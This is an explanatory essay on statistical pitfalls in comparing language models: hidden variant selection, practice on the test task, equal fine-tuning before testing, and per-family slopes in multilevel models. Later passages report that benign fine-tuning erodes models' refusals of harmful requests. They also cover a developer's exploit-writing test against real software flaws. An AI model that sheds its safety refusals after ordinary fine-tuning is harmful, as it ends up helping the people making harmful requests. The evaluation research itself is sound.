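Mathematics scores improved in the two Qwen models but not in Llama or Gemma. Jin and colleagues cite these results as support for the causal link, and the difference between Qwen and Llama fits their coefficients. The sizes of the gains fit less well. The coefficients imply a gain of roughly 10 points in mathematics for each of the first three models, but the actual gains were 0, 5 and 3. The training might have harmed mathematics performance in some other way, or the models might have learned IFEval's particular formats more than instruction following in general. In either case, this small experiment is better evidence for a developer than the causal graph, because each row compares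 the same model before and after training.

The graph also depends on which models it includes. When Jin and colleagues added Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the first factor changed from general problem-solving to a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained, though it was weaker for the Llama models. On an older version of the leaderboard, with different benchmarks and base models, the first factor was truthfulness, followed by general reasoning and then mathematics. When they applied the method to three mathematics tests, it placed college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics, an order they call counterintuitive.

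They make a much stronger case for analysing base models separately than for any particular causal arrow. They do say their causal conclusions apply only to the four base models.

### The best of 27 variants

Even a panel of unrelated models can mislead if developers choose which of their models to show. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before a release and put out the best one, according to Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*

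Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and submits the one with the highest score. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest will be about 2 points too high on average. A rival that tests and submits only one equally good model has no such bias, so the developer will appear about 2 points ahead on average. If the variants' errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), to about 1.4 points when ρ is 0.5 and 0.6 points when ρ is 0.9.

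Choosing the best variant makes sense when the variants differ, and a customer may well get a better model. But the winner's score tends to be too high, and the developer's lead partly reflects how many variants it tried. Someone comparing two training methods could credit the method for a lead that came from extra attempts. Richer developers can afford more attempts, so this bias may also contribute to correlations across a market.

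The size of the bias depends on how similar the hidden variants are, which outsiders can't observe. Yang and Chen measured how strongly the right and wrong answers of related public models correlate across questions. The correlations were 0.44 to 0.65 between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, about 0.71 among merges and light fine-tunes, about 0.78 among successive versions of a model, and about 0.90 among fine-tunes that Yang and Chen trained from one base model.

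Using these figures to correct a leaderboard would be a mistake, as Yang and Chen warn, because the random errors in the ranked score may be much less correlated. In their own family of 20 Qwen2.5-7B fine-tunes, the correlation was 0.90 over all questions pooled but only 0.56 for the average of the two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU dominates the pooled figure because it has 14,042 questions and GSM8K has only 1,319. The average gives both benchmarks equal weight, and GSM8K has much more random error.

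In a second family, five fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the variants' errors correlate at 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. GSM8K contributes 91% of the random variance in the average score, and MMLU contributes 9%. Weighting the two correlations by these shares gives 0.45, close to the actual correlation of 0.46 between the variants' errors in the average score.

This figure accounts only for how scores would vary with a new sample of questions from the same subjects. If the mix of MMLU subjects could also vary, the correlation rises to 0.92, because variants of one model tend to be strong and weak in the same subjects.

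Yang and Chen then calculate how large a lead must be to count as evidence that a developer has a better model than a given rival. Without selection, the lead must exceed 1.64 standard errors. With 27 hidden variants, it must exceed 2.31 standard errors if their scores correlate at 0.86, and 2.77 if they correlate at 0.42. The 27 variants are equivalent to about 5 independent attempts in the first case and about 19 in the second. The number of equivalent attempts is another kind of effective sample size, but here a smaller one is better because similar variants give a developer fewer chances of a lucky score.

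Correcting for selection rarely matters on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, because most leads are too small to be significant even without it. Yang and Chen compared each of 394 models with the next model down from another provider, and only three leads passed the ordinary significance test. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. If its undisclosed variants correlated at 0.56 or more, that lead would remain convincing with up to 17 variants, but not with 27. Allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs lowers the limit to eight.

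None of this shows that the leaderboard's top developer selected from hidden variants. The figure of 27 comes from a different leaderboard, and the number of hidden variants on this one is unknown. Public records cover only openly submitted models. Organisations submitted six of these on average, and about 3% submitted at least 27. A developer can avoid the bias by choosing its best variant on one set of questions and reporting that variant's score on a fresh set.

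## Newer and older models after equal practice on the test task

Developers also differ in how much practice they give their models on the kind of question used in a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Researchers agree that it is wrong to train on the test data, meaning the benchmark's own questions. A developer that adds thousands of other multiple-choice questions to its training text breaks no rule, but its model will probably do better on any multiple-choice test.

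From late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention training practices that could prepare models for benchmark tasks. Alibaba included instruction data (requests paired with answers) in the pretraining of Qwen 1.5. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's training text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures did well on benchmarks. Outsiders can't measure how much practice any of these models had, because most developers don't publish their training data. A newer model may therefore score higher than an older one because it is more capable or only because it had more practice on the test task.

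Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave every model a large amount of the same practice and then compared them again, instead of trying to estimate each model's past practice. Their study intervened on all the models to test one explanation for a difference between them, whereas most studies of a panel only observe the models.

### The gap at equal compute

The panel has 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, all now far behind the best models. It includes only models whose developers disclosed the number of training tokens, which the team needed to estimate training compute. The dividing line between older and newer models is November 2023, and moving it by two months in either direction doesn't change the conclusions.

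The team fitted this regression to the scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Extra compute doesn't raise accuracy until it passes the threshold c, after which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal compute. ε is the unexplained remainder.

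Comparing models at equal compute can match models of very different sizes. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion, which works out to about 7 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ operations. The regression therefore treats them as nearly equal in scale, although Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters.

Newer models outscored older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Both differences are statistically significant, with standard errors clustered by model family so that related models don't count as independent evidence. Eight of the older models are from the Pythia family, and Alibaba trained eight of the 20 models dated 2024.

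The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Many older models improved greatly, some from chance level, while newer ones gained little. The newer models' remaining lead was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark.

A second set of regressions splits the newer models' lead into the part due to practice and the rest. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

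| Benchmark | Lead before fine-tuning | Part attributed to practice | Remainder, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 7.1 | −0.4 (−2.2 to +1.4) |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 16.8 | 0.0 (−6.3 to +6.3) |

The parts don't add up exactly to the lead because the second set of regressions uses a slightly different curve for compute. The MMLU result is fairly precise. On GSM8K, the newer models could still have a real advantage of several points, although most of the 19-point lead is gone.

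### Recreating the gap on purpose

In the most convincing check, the team produced a similar gap using only older models. For each older model above a minimum amount of compute, it fine-tuned a copy on the task data. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. The fine-tuning certainly caused this lead, because it was the only difference between each copy and its original. The lead disappeared when the team fine-tuned both the copies and the originals further on the same data.

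This experiment shows that unequal practice can produce a gap of the right size and that equal practice can remove it. It doesn't show that equal practice would leave other kinds of advantage intact.

Newer models also had no significant lead on MMLU in a cloze format, even without extra fine-tuning. MMLU questions normally come with four listed answers, and the model responds with a letter. The cloze format leaves out the list, and the evaluator records which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

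The reverse happened with HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions. Both normally use the cloze format, and newer models had no significant lead on either until the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. The lead was then about as large as on MMLU. Newer models therefore seem better at choosing a letter, but not necessarily more knowledgeable. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, because the lead changes with the format even when the questions are the same.

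### Families, rankings and sudden jumps

Fine-tuning changed comparisons between model families as much as comparisons between newer and older models. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, and every Pythia model was close to chance. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose with compute in much the same way in all three families. A customer choosing a base model to fine-tune on similar tasks would have learned little from the original scores beyond how much compute each model had used.

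Individual models also changed rank after equal practice. On GSM8K, the average model moved 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16. The best accuracy available for a given amount of compute had appeared to improve since November 2023, but after equal practice that improvement was about a sixth as large.

The fine-tuning also changed the evidence about emergence, the pattern in which models perform near chance up to some scale and then improve sharply. Without practice, the older models began to improve on MMLU at about 10²² training operations, roughly the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After 64,000 practice examples, improvement began at about 6 × 10²⁰, close to that of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. A straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variance in accuracy before practice and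 95% after it.

Extra compute made small models better able to learn MMLU, but the usual test couldn't detect this. Someone who tested only small, unpractised models might therefore have concluded that the extra compute did nothing for them on the task. Measuring accuracy with the Brier score, a smoother measure, did not remove the jump.

### Could fine-tuning erase real differences?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues interpret the result using a causal model in which a later training date can raise accuracy directly, or can do so through compute or through practice on the test task. Fine-tuning sets practice to the same level in every language model. This interpretation assumes that extra practice stops helping beyond some point (saturation), so a model that had already practised loses that advantage. It also assumes that practice after pretraining works much like practice during it, and that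 practice adds the same amount to every model's accuracy.

They argue that the fine-tuning probably reached saturation because older models caught up with newer ones. This is weak support, since older models could also catch up if the fine-tuning taught them something newer models had been better at. The models may have learned mathematics from the 600,000 problems, as well as the format of GSM8K. If a developer had made its model better at mathematics by finding excellent training problems, training rival models on similar problems would remove its lead, even though that lead was real and useful to anyone using the model as released. The cloze results make this less of a concern for MMLU, but GSM8K has no equivalent check.

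Later research suggests that fine-tuning often draws out abilities a model already has. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned 18 models on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks in two ways. LoRA, a common method, trains a small addition to the model's weights. The other method only adds a fixed list of numbers to each layer's output. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.5% with LoRA and 74.6% with the fixed shift. Because the shift is the same for every question, any difference between the model's answers to two questions must come from the original model. This supports the idea that practice mostly reveals existing ability, but it doesn't rule out new learning from 600,000 mathematics problems.

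Some differences also remain after equal practice. In the original study, models with more compute still scored higher after fine-tuning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. This average lead nearly vanished after equal practice, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model, stayed ahead.

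The procedure could also damage newer models and so hide a real advantage. At the standard learning rate, the newer models Qwen 2, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and two OLMo models lost accuracy, so the team used a rate ten times lower for them. To check whether the settings had favoured older models, the team chose the best of five learning rates for each newer model on MMLU and left the older models' rates unchanged. This only moved the newer models from 0.5 points behind the older ones to 0.5 points ahead.

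Choosing a better learning rate may not completely remove the problem. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining, tuning the learning rate for each. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2% to 3% worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had done better before the tuning. They did not find this in OLMo's 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Newer models often have far more training tokens per parameter, so the same fine-tuning could make some of them perform worse.

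On some harder benchmarks, the newer models kept part of their lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the models on five more benchmarks without designing new practice data for them. The lead essentially disappeared on GPQA and on MuSR, a reasoning test. It fell by 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and remained significant on both.

They suggest that the practice data wasn't relevant enough, since most of the practice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. They may be right, but the estimated lead is still 1.6 points, and newer models could be better at harder questions. If researchers attribute every remaining lead to irrelevant practice data, no result could count against the theory.

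### What about one developer's data?

The study gives good evidence that practice explains most of the average lead of newer models on MMLU and GSM8K. It gives much weaker evidence about any single developer's choice of data, because the variable N records a date, not a training method, and the study did not measure how much of the relevant data each model was trained on. Alibaba says it used instruction data for Qwen 1.5, and the results fit that explanation, but Qwen 1.5 differs from Llama 2 in many other ways.

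When the team divided the same models by language instead of date, those trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K at equal compute. That result alone might have led someone to recommend adding Chinese text to the training data. After equal fine-tuning, this lead also became small and insignificant.

Retraining gives more direct evidence about data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trained over 500 models to compare ways of selecting data, and found that choosing web pages similar to benchmark questions raised scores as much as using 2.1 times the compute would have. It also somewhat weakened broader abilities, a trade-off that comparing newer and older models on two benchmarks can't reveal.

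### 61 models and 24 benchmarks

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They gave every model the same fine-tuning for a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. The benchmarks' rankings of the models, which often differed without this fine-tuning, then agreed much more closely, and a single factor could explain nearly all the variation in scores.

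With exactly one factor, and after subtracting each benchmark's average, every score would be a product:

score of model i on benchmark j = a_i × b_j

Each model would have one number a_i for its overall potential, and each benchmark would have one number b_j for how strongly its scores depend on that potential. If one model had twice the potential of another, its score would be twice as far from the average on every benchmark.

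This pattern is stronger than the general factor Epoch AI found in published scores, but it describes models after equal practice, which removes much of the specialisation that developers add by training for particular skills. The remaining differences between models may come mostly from the scale and general quality of pretraining, which affect every benchmark. A single factor after equal practice is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's "contingent" world, in which each skill needs separate work.

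Wang and Heckel obtained a similar result for two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, by a different method. They first trained each model by reinforcement learning on one question with its answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding each response that matched the model's most common answer. The rank correlation between the two tests rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Scores on held-out questions were nearly as high as on the practice questions, so the models had not simply overfitted the test.

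Their experiments also show that the choice of practice data can substantially affect results. When they fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. A ranking after "equal practice" may therefore favour models that suit the chosen data.

The ranking of models can also depend on how much they practice. *No Second Run* (2026), a developer's report on its own new model, finds that some models start lower but gain more from each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data, so with enough practice they can overtake others. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, however, led the developer's model both before and after the same fine-tuning, on two sets of benchmarks.

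### Closed models and safety tests

To give a model extra practice, evaluators need its weights or a fine-tuning service from its developer. They can't do this with many closed models. Where a service exists, it may restrict the data and settings, and the developer may run safety checks or add other training that outsiders can't see. The original regression also requires knowing the amount of compute used to train each model, which many developers of closed models don't disclose.

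Another obstacle is that fine-tuning takes far more compute than testing. Fine-tuning the original 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, compared with 400 hours for all the testing. Wang and Heckel report that fine-tuning and testing one small model on GSM8K took 32 times as much compute as ordinary testing, or 6.6 times as much with their own method.

For safety tests, the larger problem is that fine-tuning can change the behaviour being tested. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

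Giving two models the same fine-tuning can reverse their safety ranking. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests and Qwen3-8B with 3.1%. After LoRA fine-tuning on three sets of ordinary instructions, with three runs per set, Llama complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests and Qwen with 23% to 34%. Customers who plan to fine-tune a model need to know how much of its safety it keeps afterwards, but those who will use it unchanged do not.

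Practice data that looks unrelated to safety can still weaken a model's refusals. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, practice on GSM8K mathematics problems left refusals nearly unchanged in most models, including Llama-3.1-8B, but raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies may have used different training settings or safety tests, but an evaluator could not assume that mathematics practice is harmless. In Cao and colleagues' study, changing only the random seed shifted harmful compliance by up to 26 points.

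Giving every model the same refusal training would be the closest equivalent to practising for a safety test, but it could hide the effect of the developers' own refusal training, which is often what the evaluator wants to measure. If one developer had trained its models carefully to refuse and another hadn't, equal refusal training might make their models equally safe in the laboratory while the released versions remained very different.

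## Statistical models that give each family its own trend

A multilevel model estimates how safety changes with capability among each developer's models, and how much this trend differs between developers. It needs only the models' scores, so researchers can also use it for closed models they can't fine-tune.

For model i of developer j, a simple version is

y_ij = (α + a_j) + (β + b_j) x_ij + e_ij

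The safety score y and the remainder e are defined as in the within-between regression, and x is again the model's capability minus its developer's average. The average developer has intercept α and slope β. Developer j's intercept differs from α by a_j and its slope differs from β by b_j. Statisticians call a_j the random intercept and b_j the random slope.

A pooled regression sets every a_j and b_j to zero, so all developers share one line. Fitting a separate regression for each developer gives very noisy slopes when each has only three or four models. A multilevel model assumes that the slopes come from a normal distribution and estimates its mean and its standard deviation, τ. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes this approach, usually called partial pooling, as a compromise between analysing each group separately and analysing all the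 data together.

### Combining one developer's slope with the others

Suppose one developer's models have an estimated slope of −0.5, so that safety falls by half a point for each extra point of capability, with a standard error s of 0.4. Across developers, slopes average +0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The weight on the developer's own estimate is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36

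and the compromise estimate is

0.2 + 0.36 × (−0.5 − 0.2) = −0.05

with a standard deviation of √(0.36 × 0.16) = 0.24. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives the same formulas for a different problem, estimating how well a model performs on small subgroups.

The 95% interval runs from about −0.52 to +0.42, so the slope could be positive or negative. The chance that it is negative is 59%, compared with 89% when estimated from the developer's own models alone. For a developer with no models in the panel, the slope can be predicted only from the distribution across developers. That distribution is normal with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.3, so there is a 25% chance that the next developer's models become less safe as they become more capable, even though the average slope is positive.

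A developer can still stand out under partial pooling. If this developer had enough models to reduce its standard error to 0.1, the weight on its own data would be 0.9 and the estimate would be −0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that the compromise has a smaller average squared error than the raw estimate. In this example the error, averaged over developers, falls from 0.16 to 0.06. However, the compromise tends to be worse than the raw estimate for a developer whose true slope is more than about 0.58 from the mean. Only about 5% of developers would be that unusual, but a developer with a new approach to safety could be one of them.

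The compromise also depends on which other developers are in the panel. If their slopes averaged −0.2 instead of +0.2, this developer's estimated slope would be −0.31 instead of −0.05, with a 90% chance of being negative, even though its own models had not changed.

### Predicting performance across families

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, let families differ in only one respect, how efficiently they turn training compute into capability. For model m of family f, they assume

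σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

B_im ≈ γ_i · S_m

E is the error rate on the task they want to predict, and σ⁻¹ converts it to log-odds. S is a short list of capabilities, C is training compute, and B is the model's error on an ordinary benchmark i. Only θ and ν carry the subscript f. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ w_f log C_m + b_f

where w_f = β · θ_f and b_f = β · ν_f + α. Each family therefore has its own line against compute, while all families share one curve against capability.

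Ruan and colleagues calculate S directly from benchmark scores. When they need a family's line against compute, they fit it to that family alone, so this isn't partial pooling.

Their main panel has 77 base models from 21 families, all far behind today's best. Some families score much higher than others at similar compute. The largest BLOOM model used slightly more compute than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 (3.9 × 10²³ operations against 3.4 × 10²³), but it scored 31% on MMLU and the Qwen model scored 69%. Guessing gives 25%. Three principal components account for about 97% of the variance in the benchmark scores. Within families, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with R² above 0.9. A line always fits two points perfectly, so this R² is informative only for the larger families, not for those with two models.

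The team fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then used the curves to predict how the 30 stronger models would perform. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, on which earlier research had reported sudden jumps in ability. Predictions based on capability were much more accurate than those based on compute. For two arithmetic tasks, the team lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores.

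They also used much weaker models to predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent. This was a smaller test, because only the top 10% of models on each agent benchmark were held out. The most convincing test used models that did not yet exist when the team published its fitted formulas in May 2024. By September, the team had checked the formulas on 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well.

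Such forecasts can succeed without identifying any causes, because they require only that the benchmarks and the task keep improving together. HumanEval, a programming test, has a large weight in the formulas for agents, and Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming ability drives agent performance. They may be right, but the formulas would predict just as well if the developers that invested in programming data also invested in tool use. In that case, adding programming data alone might do nothing for agents. Testing on held-out models can't distinguish these explanations if their developers had the same habits as the others.

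A family's efficiency is also an imperfect measure of its training recipe. Microsoft's Phi models get unusually high capability from little compute, but the calculation leaves out the compute used to generate their synthetic training data. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't transfer directly to decisions about pretraining, and that it ignores leaked test questions and differences in efficiency within a family.

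### Slopes that differ in size and in sign

This study's published benchmark scores also show how badly an average slope can describe individual families. The table gives the slope of a straight line fitted to those scores separately for each of eight families.

| Family | Change in TruthfulQA score per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | +10 points |
| Llama (first generation) | +7 |
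| Falcon | +3 |
| BLOOM | −1 |
| OPT | −3 |
| XGLM | −4 |
| GPT-Neo and GPT-J | −6 |
| Pythia | −6 |

The eight slopes average almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. Someone who reported only the average could conclude that compute makes no difference to TruthfulQA scores.

Part of the spread may come from fitting straight lines to a curved trend. Most of the families with falling scores used less compute than those with rising scores, so a single curve that falls and then rises would produce some of the same differences. But no single curve can explain all of them, because between about 7 × 10²¹ and 57 × 10²¹ operations, Qwen 1.5's score rose from 38% to 47% while the GPT-Neo family's fell from 40% to 32%.

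In other cases, the trend has the same direction in every family and only its steepness varies. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Their error falls with model size in all five families tested. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but only by 0.93 in Ministral-3, so a tenfold increase would cut the error by 60% in the first family and 21% in the second. If the five families were a random sample with normally distributed slopes (on a logarithmic scale), there would be about a 7% chance that probes get worse with model size in a sixth family. A developer working with a different family could therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the trend, but not about its steepness.

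*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) estimates size slopes with a full multilevel model. The benchmark contains exam questions in 91 languages, but this analysis uses only those whose answers don't depend on the region, such as mathematics questions. The regression predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a random intercept and slope for each family and random intercepts for languages and questions. The average slope is 0.43, with a credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.14 to 0.73. Without the question intercepts, the average slope is 0.34.

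| Family | Models | Size slope |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 2 | 0.079 |
| Aya Expanse | 2 | 0.284 |
| Qwen | 8 | 0.315 |
| Llama | 2 | 0.340 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0.415 |
| Gemma | 6 | 0.567 |

Larger models do better in all six families, but the slopes range from 0.08 to 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Assuming the slopes are based on the natural logarithm of model size, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 in Apertus and 3.7 in Gemma. The true spread is probably wider than 0.16, because partial pooling pulls these estimates towards their average.

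Four of the six slopes are each estimated from only two models. The regression also has no term for how far an individual model departs from its family's line, so it treats thousands of answers from two models as much stronger evidence about the effect of size than they are. Apertus may gain little from size, or its 70-billion-parameter model may have turned out badly. Gemma has more models, but they mix a first-generation model with later ones.

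Romanou and colleagues also tested whether the gap between English and other languages is smaller in larger models, and found no reliable evidence that it is. Their regression for this question assumed the same trend in every family. In the published average accuracies, the gap shrinks from 16.3 to 10.1 points between the two Llama models and from 9.2 to 4.0 points between the 4- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, but stays at 9.2 points in Apertus. These figures don't contradict the regression, which also included some smaller models, but they suggest that it should have used a random slope to let the trend in the gap vary by family.

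### When a pooled effect looks like nothing

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) uses random slopes to study tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens into which a model splits a word. Fertility varies between languages, so a slope can be estimated for each of seven models. On reasoning benchmarks, an increase of one standard deviation in fertility is associated with an average drop of 5.1 points in accuracy. The slopes differ between models with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and these differences account for 12.1% of the total variance in scores. A reader who looked only at the average might dismiss fertility as unimportant, because the average's 90% interval runs from a drop of 11.2 points to a gain of 0.7.

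Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that fertility has opposing effects in different models, which cancel out to zero on average. The differences between models are a useful finding, but the team overstates the cancellation. The average is uncertain, but at −5.1 points it is not close to zero. If the slopes are normally distributed with the published mean and standard deviation, about 19% of models would have a positive slope, or one or two of the seven. The team doesn't publish the seven slopes, so readers can't check which models, if any, have one.

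The seven slopes also contain less information than seven independent ones would, because the two Qwen models share a tokenizer, as do the two models from the Indian developer Sarvam. The regression adjusts for how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembles its representation of English. If splitting words into many tokens weakens that resemblance, the adjustment removes part of fertility's effect. Uppadhyay and colleagues describe all their coefficients as correlational.

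### The limits of a small number of families

The spread of slopes is usually the least certain estimate in a multilevel model. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.3 in the invented example came from six developers. Even if the analyst knew each developer's slope exactly, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.19 to 0.74. With 30 developers, it would run from 0.24 to 0.40. This uncertainty affects every conclusion about the developer whose own slope was −0.5.

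| True standard deviation of slopes | Compromise estimate | Chance that this developer's slope is negative | Chance for an unseen developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.06 | 37% | 16% |
| 0.3 | −0.05 | 59% | 25% |
| 0.7 | −0.33 | 83% | 39% |

The estimated spread can also be zero by chance. This happened to the variance between families in the study of robotic health attendants, which had only four families. If it happens to the spread of slopes, every developer gets the average slope, even if its own models follow a different trend. A Bayesian analysis can avoid this with a prior that favours some variation, but with few families the estimates then depend heavily on the prior. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay and colleagues note that the prior pulls their seven slopes strongly towards each other.

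Small families have a similar problem. If individual models scatter around their developer's line with a standard deviation of 5 points, two models that are 10 points apart in capability give a slope with a standard error of 5√2 / 10 = 0.71. With τ at 0.3, the estimate reported for that developer puts only 15% of its weight on the developer's own slope and 85% on the average across developers. A third model halfway between the two wouldn't reduce the standard error, though it would help show whether the trend is straight.

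Researchers also tend to include developers whose models are popular, cheap or open-weight, so the developers in a panel are not a random sample. The 25% chance for an unseen developer applies only to one that resembles those in the panel. It may not apply to a new company with an unusual approach, or to an established one that has just overhauled its safety training.

More families would reduce statistical uncertainty, but they wouldn't remove a confounder that varies within families. Suppose each extra point of capability by itself lowers safety by 0.5 points, but every developer gives its more capable models extra safety training, which adds 0.7 points of safety per point of capability. Every family would then have a slope of +0.2. A multilevel model would estimate that slope correctly and find that it doesn't vary between developers, and each added family would make the estimate more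 precise. But raising capability without the extra safety training would still lower safety. Random intercepts and slopes describe how families differ, as does separating leaderboard entries by base model, but neither method explains why a developer's own models differ.

### What a study should report

A claim about one developer should come with the number of its models, the range of capability they cover, and the slope estimated from those models alone, with its standard error. Readers can then see how much partial pooling changed the result. They also need the average slope and the standard deviation of slopes across developers, each with an interval. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou and colleagues publish each family's slope but not the standard deviation of the slopes. Uppadhyay and colleagues publish the standard deviation but not each family's slope, though both would be easy to publish.

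Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, propose a single number for how well an average slope describes a varied panel:

reliability = β² / (β² + the variance of the slopes)

In the invented example, the reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09) = 0.31. For more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the reliability of the slope of benchmark scores on model size is 0.53. The slopes vary with the benchmark, the contributor (a grouping based on who submitted the model and how), the architecture and the type of fine-tuning. If the slopes are normally distributed, about 14% are negative.

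The reliability is 0.97 for a general capability factor estimated from the individual answers. Some of this improvement is expected, because the first figure counts differences between benchmarks as variation in the slope, and a general factor largely removes those differences. Still, it is good evidence that the relation between size and general capability is much more stable than the relation between size and a raw score. This may not hold for safety, since many safety benchmarks correlate only weakly with one another.

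Hardy and colleagues also include two points that other studies often leave out. They warn against reading the differences between contributors as causal effects, because contributors differ in training, documentation and much else. They also disclose that a more flexible version of their regression, in which intercepts and slopes could correlate, had a singular fit, which usually means that there is too little data to estimate so many separate variances. Since even 4,000 models can be too few for a complicated specification, a study of 20 should report which specifications it tried.

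The conclusions can depend on how the statistical model is specified. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares six language models on MMLU-Pro and finds that a mixed model (another name for a multilevel model) can change which ranking claims are credible, but only if the random effects are specified correctly, which they were not in the paper's first attempt. A study should therefore state which intercepts and slopes it allowed to vary, and repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time.

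The most useful addition would often be a list of what changed between the developer's models, including size, data, reinforcement learning, refusal training and release date. If the list showed that the most capable model also had the most refusal training, readers would know that the slope can't separate the effects of capability and refusal training, however narrow its interval.

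## Evidence from inside one developer's training

Developers can compare versions of a model that outsiders never see, and these comparisons can contradict what the released models suggest. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data. The model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot had also trained a version without removing this material, and it solved 90.5%, which suggests that the filtering made the model worse at hacking. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so someone who compared only K3 and K3.1 Pro could conclude that the filtering had made the model better at hacking.

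### Two releases and an unreleased version

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot obtained the 90.5%. Each task concerns a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code the attacker chooses. The unfiltered version got credit for a task if it succeeded within three attempts.

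The rise from 33.3% to 81% therefore has two parts:

- filtering: 81.0 − 90.5 = −9.5 points
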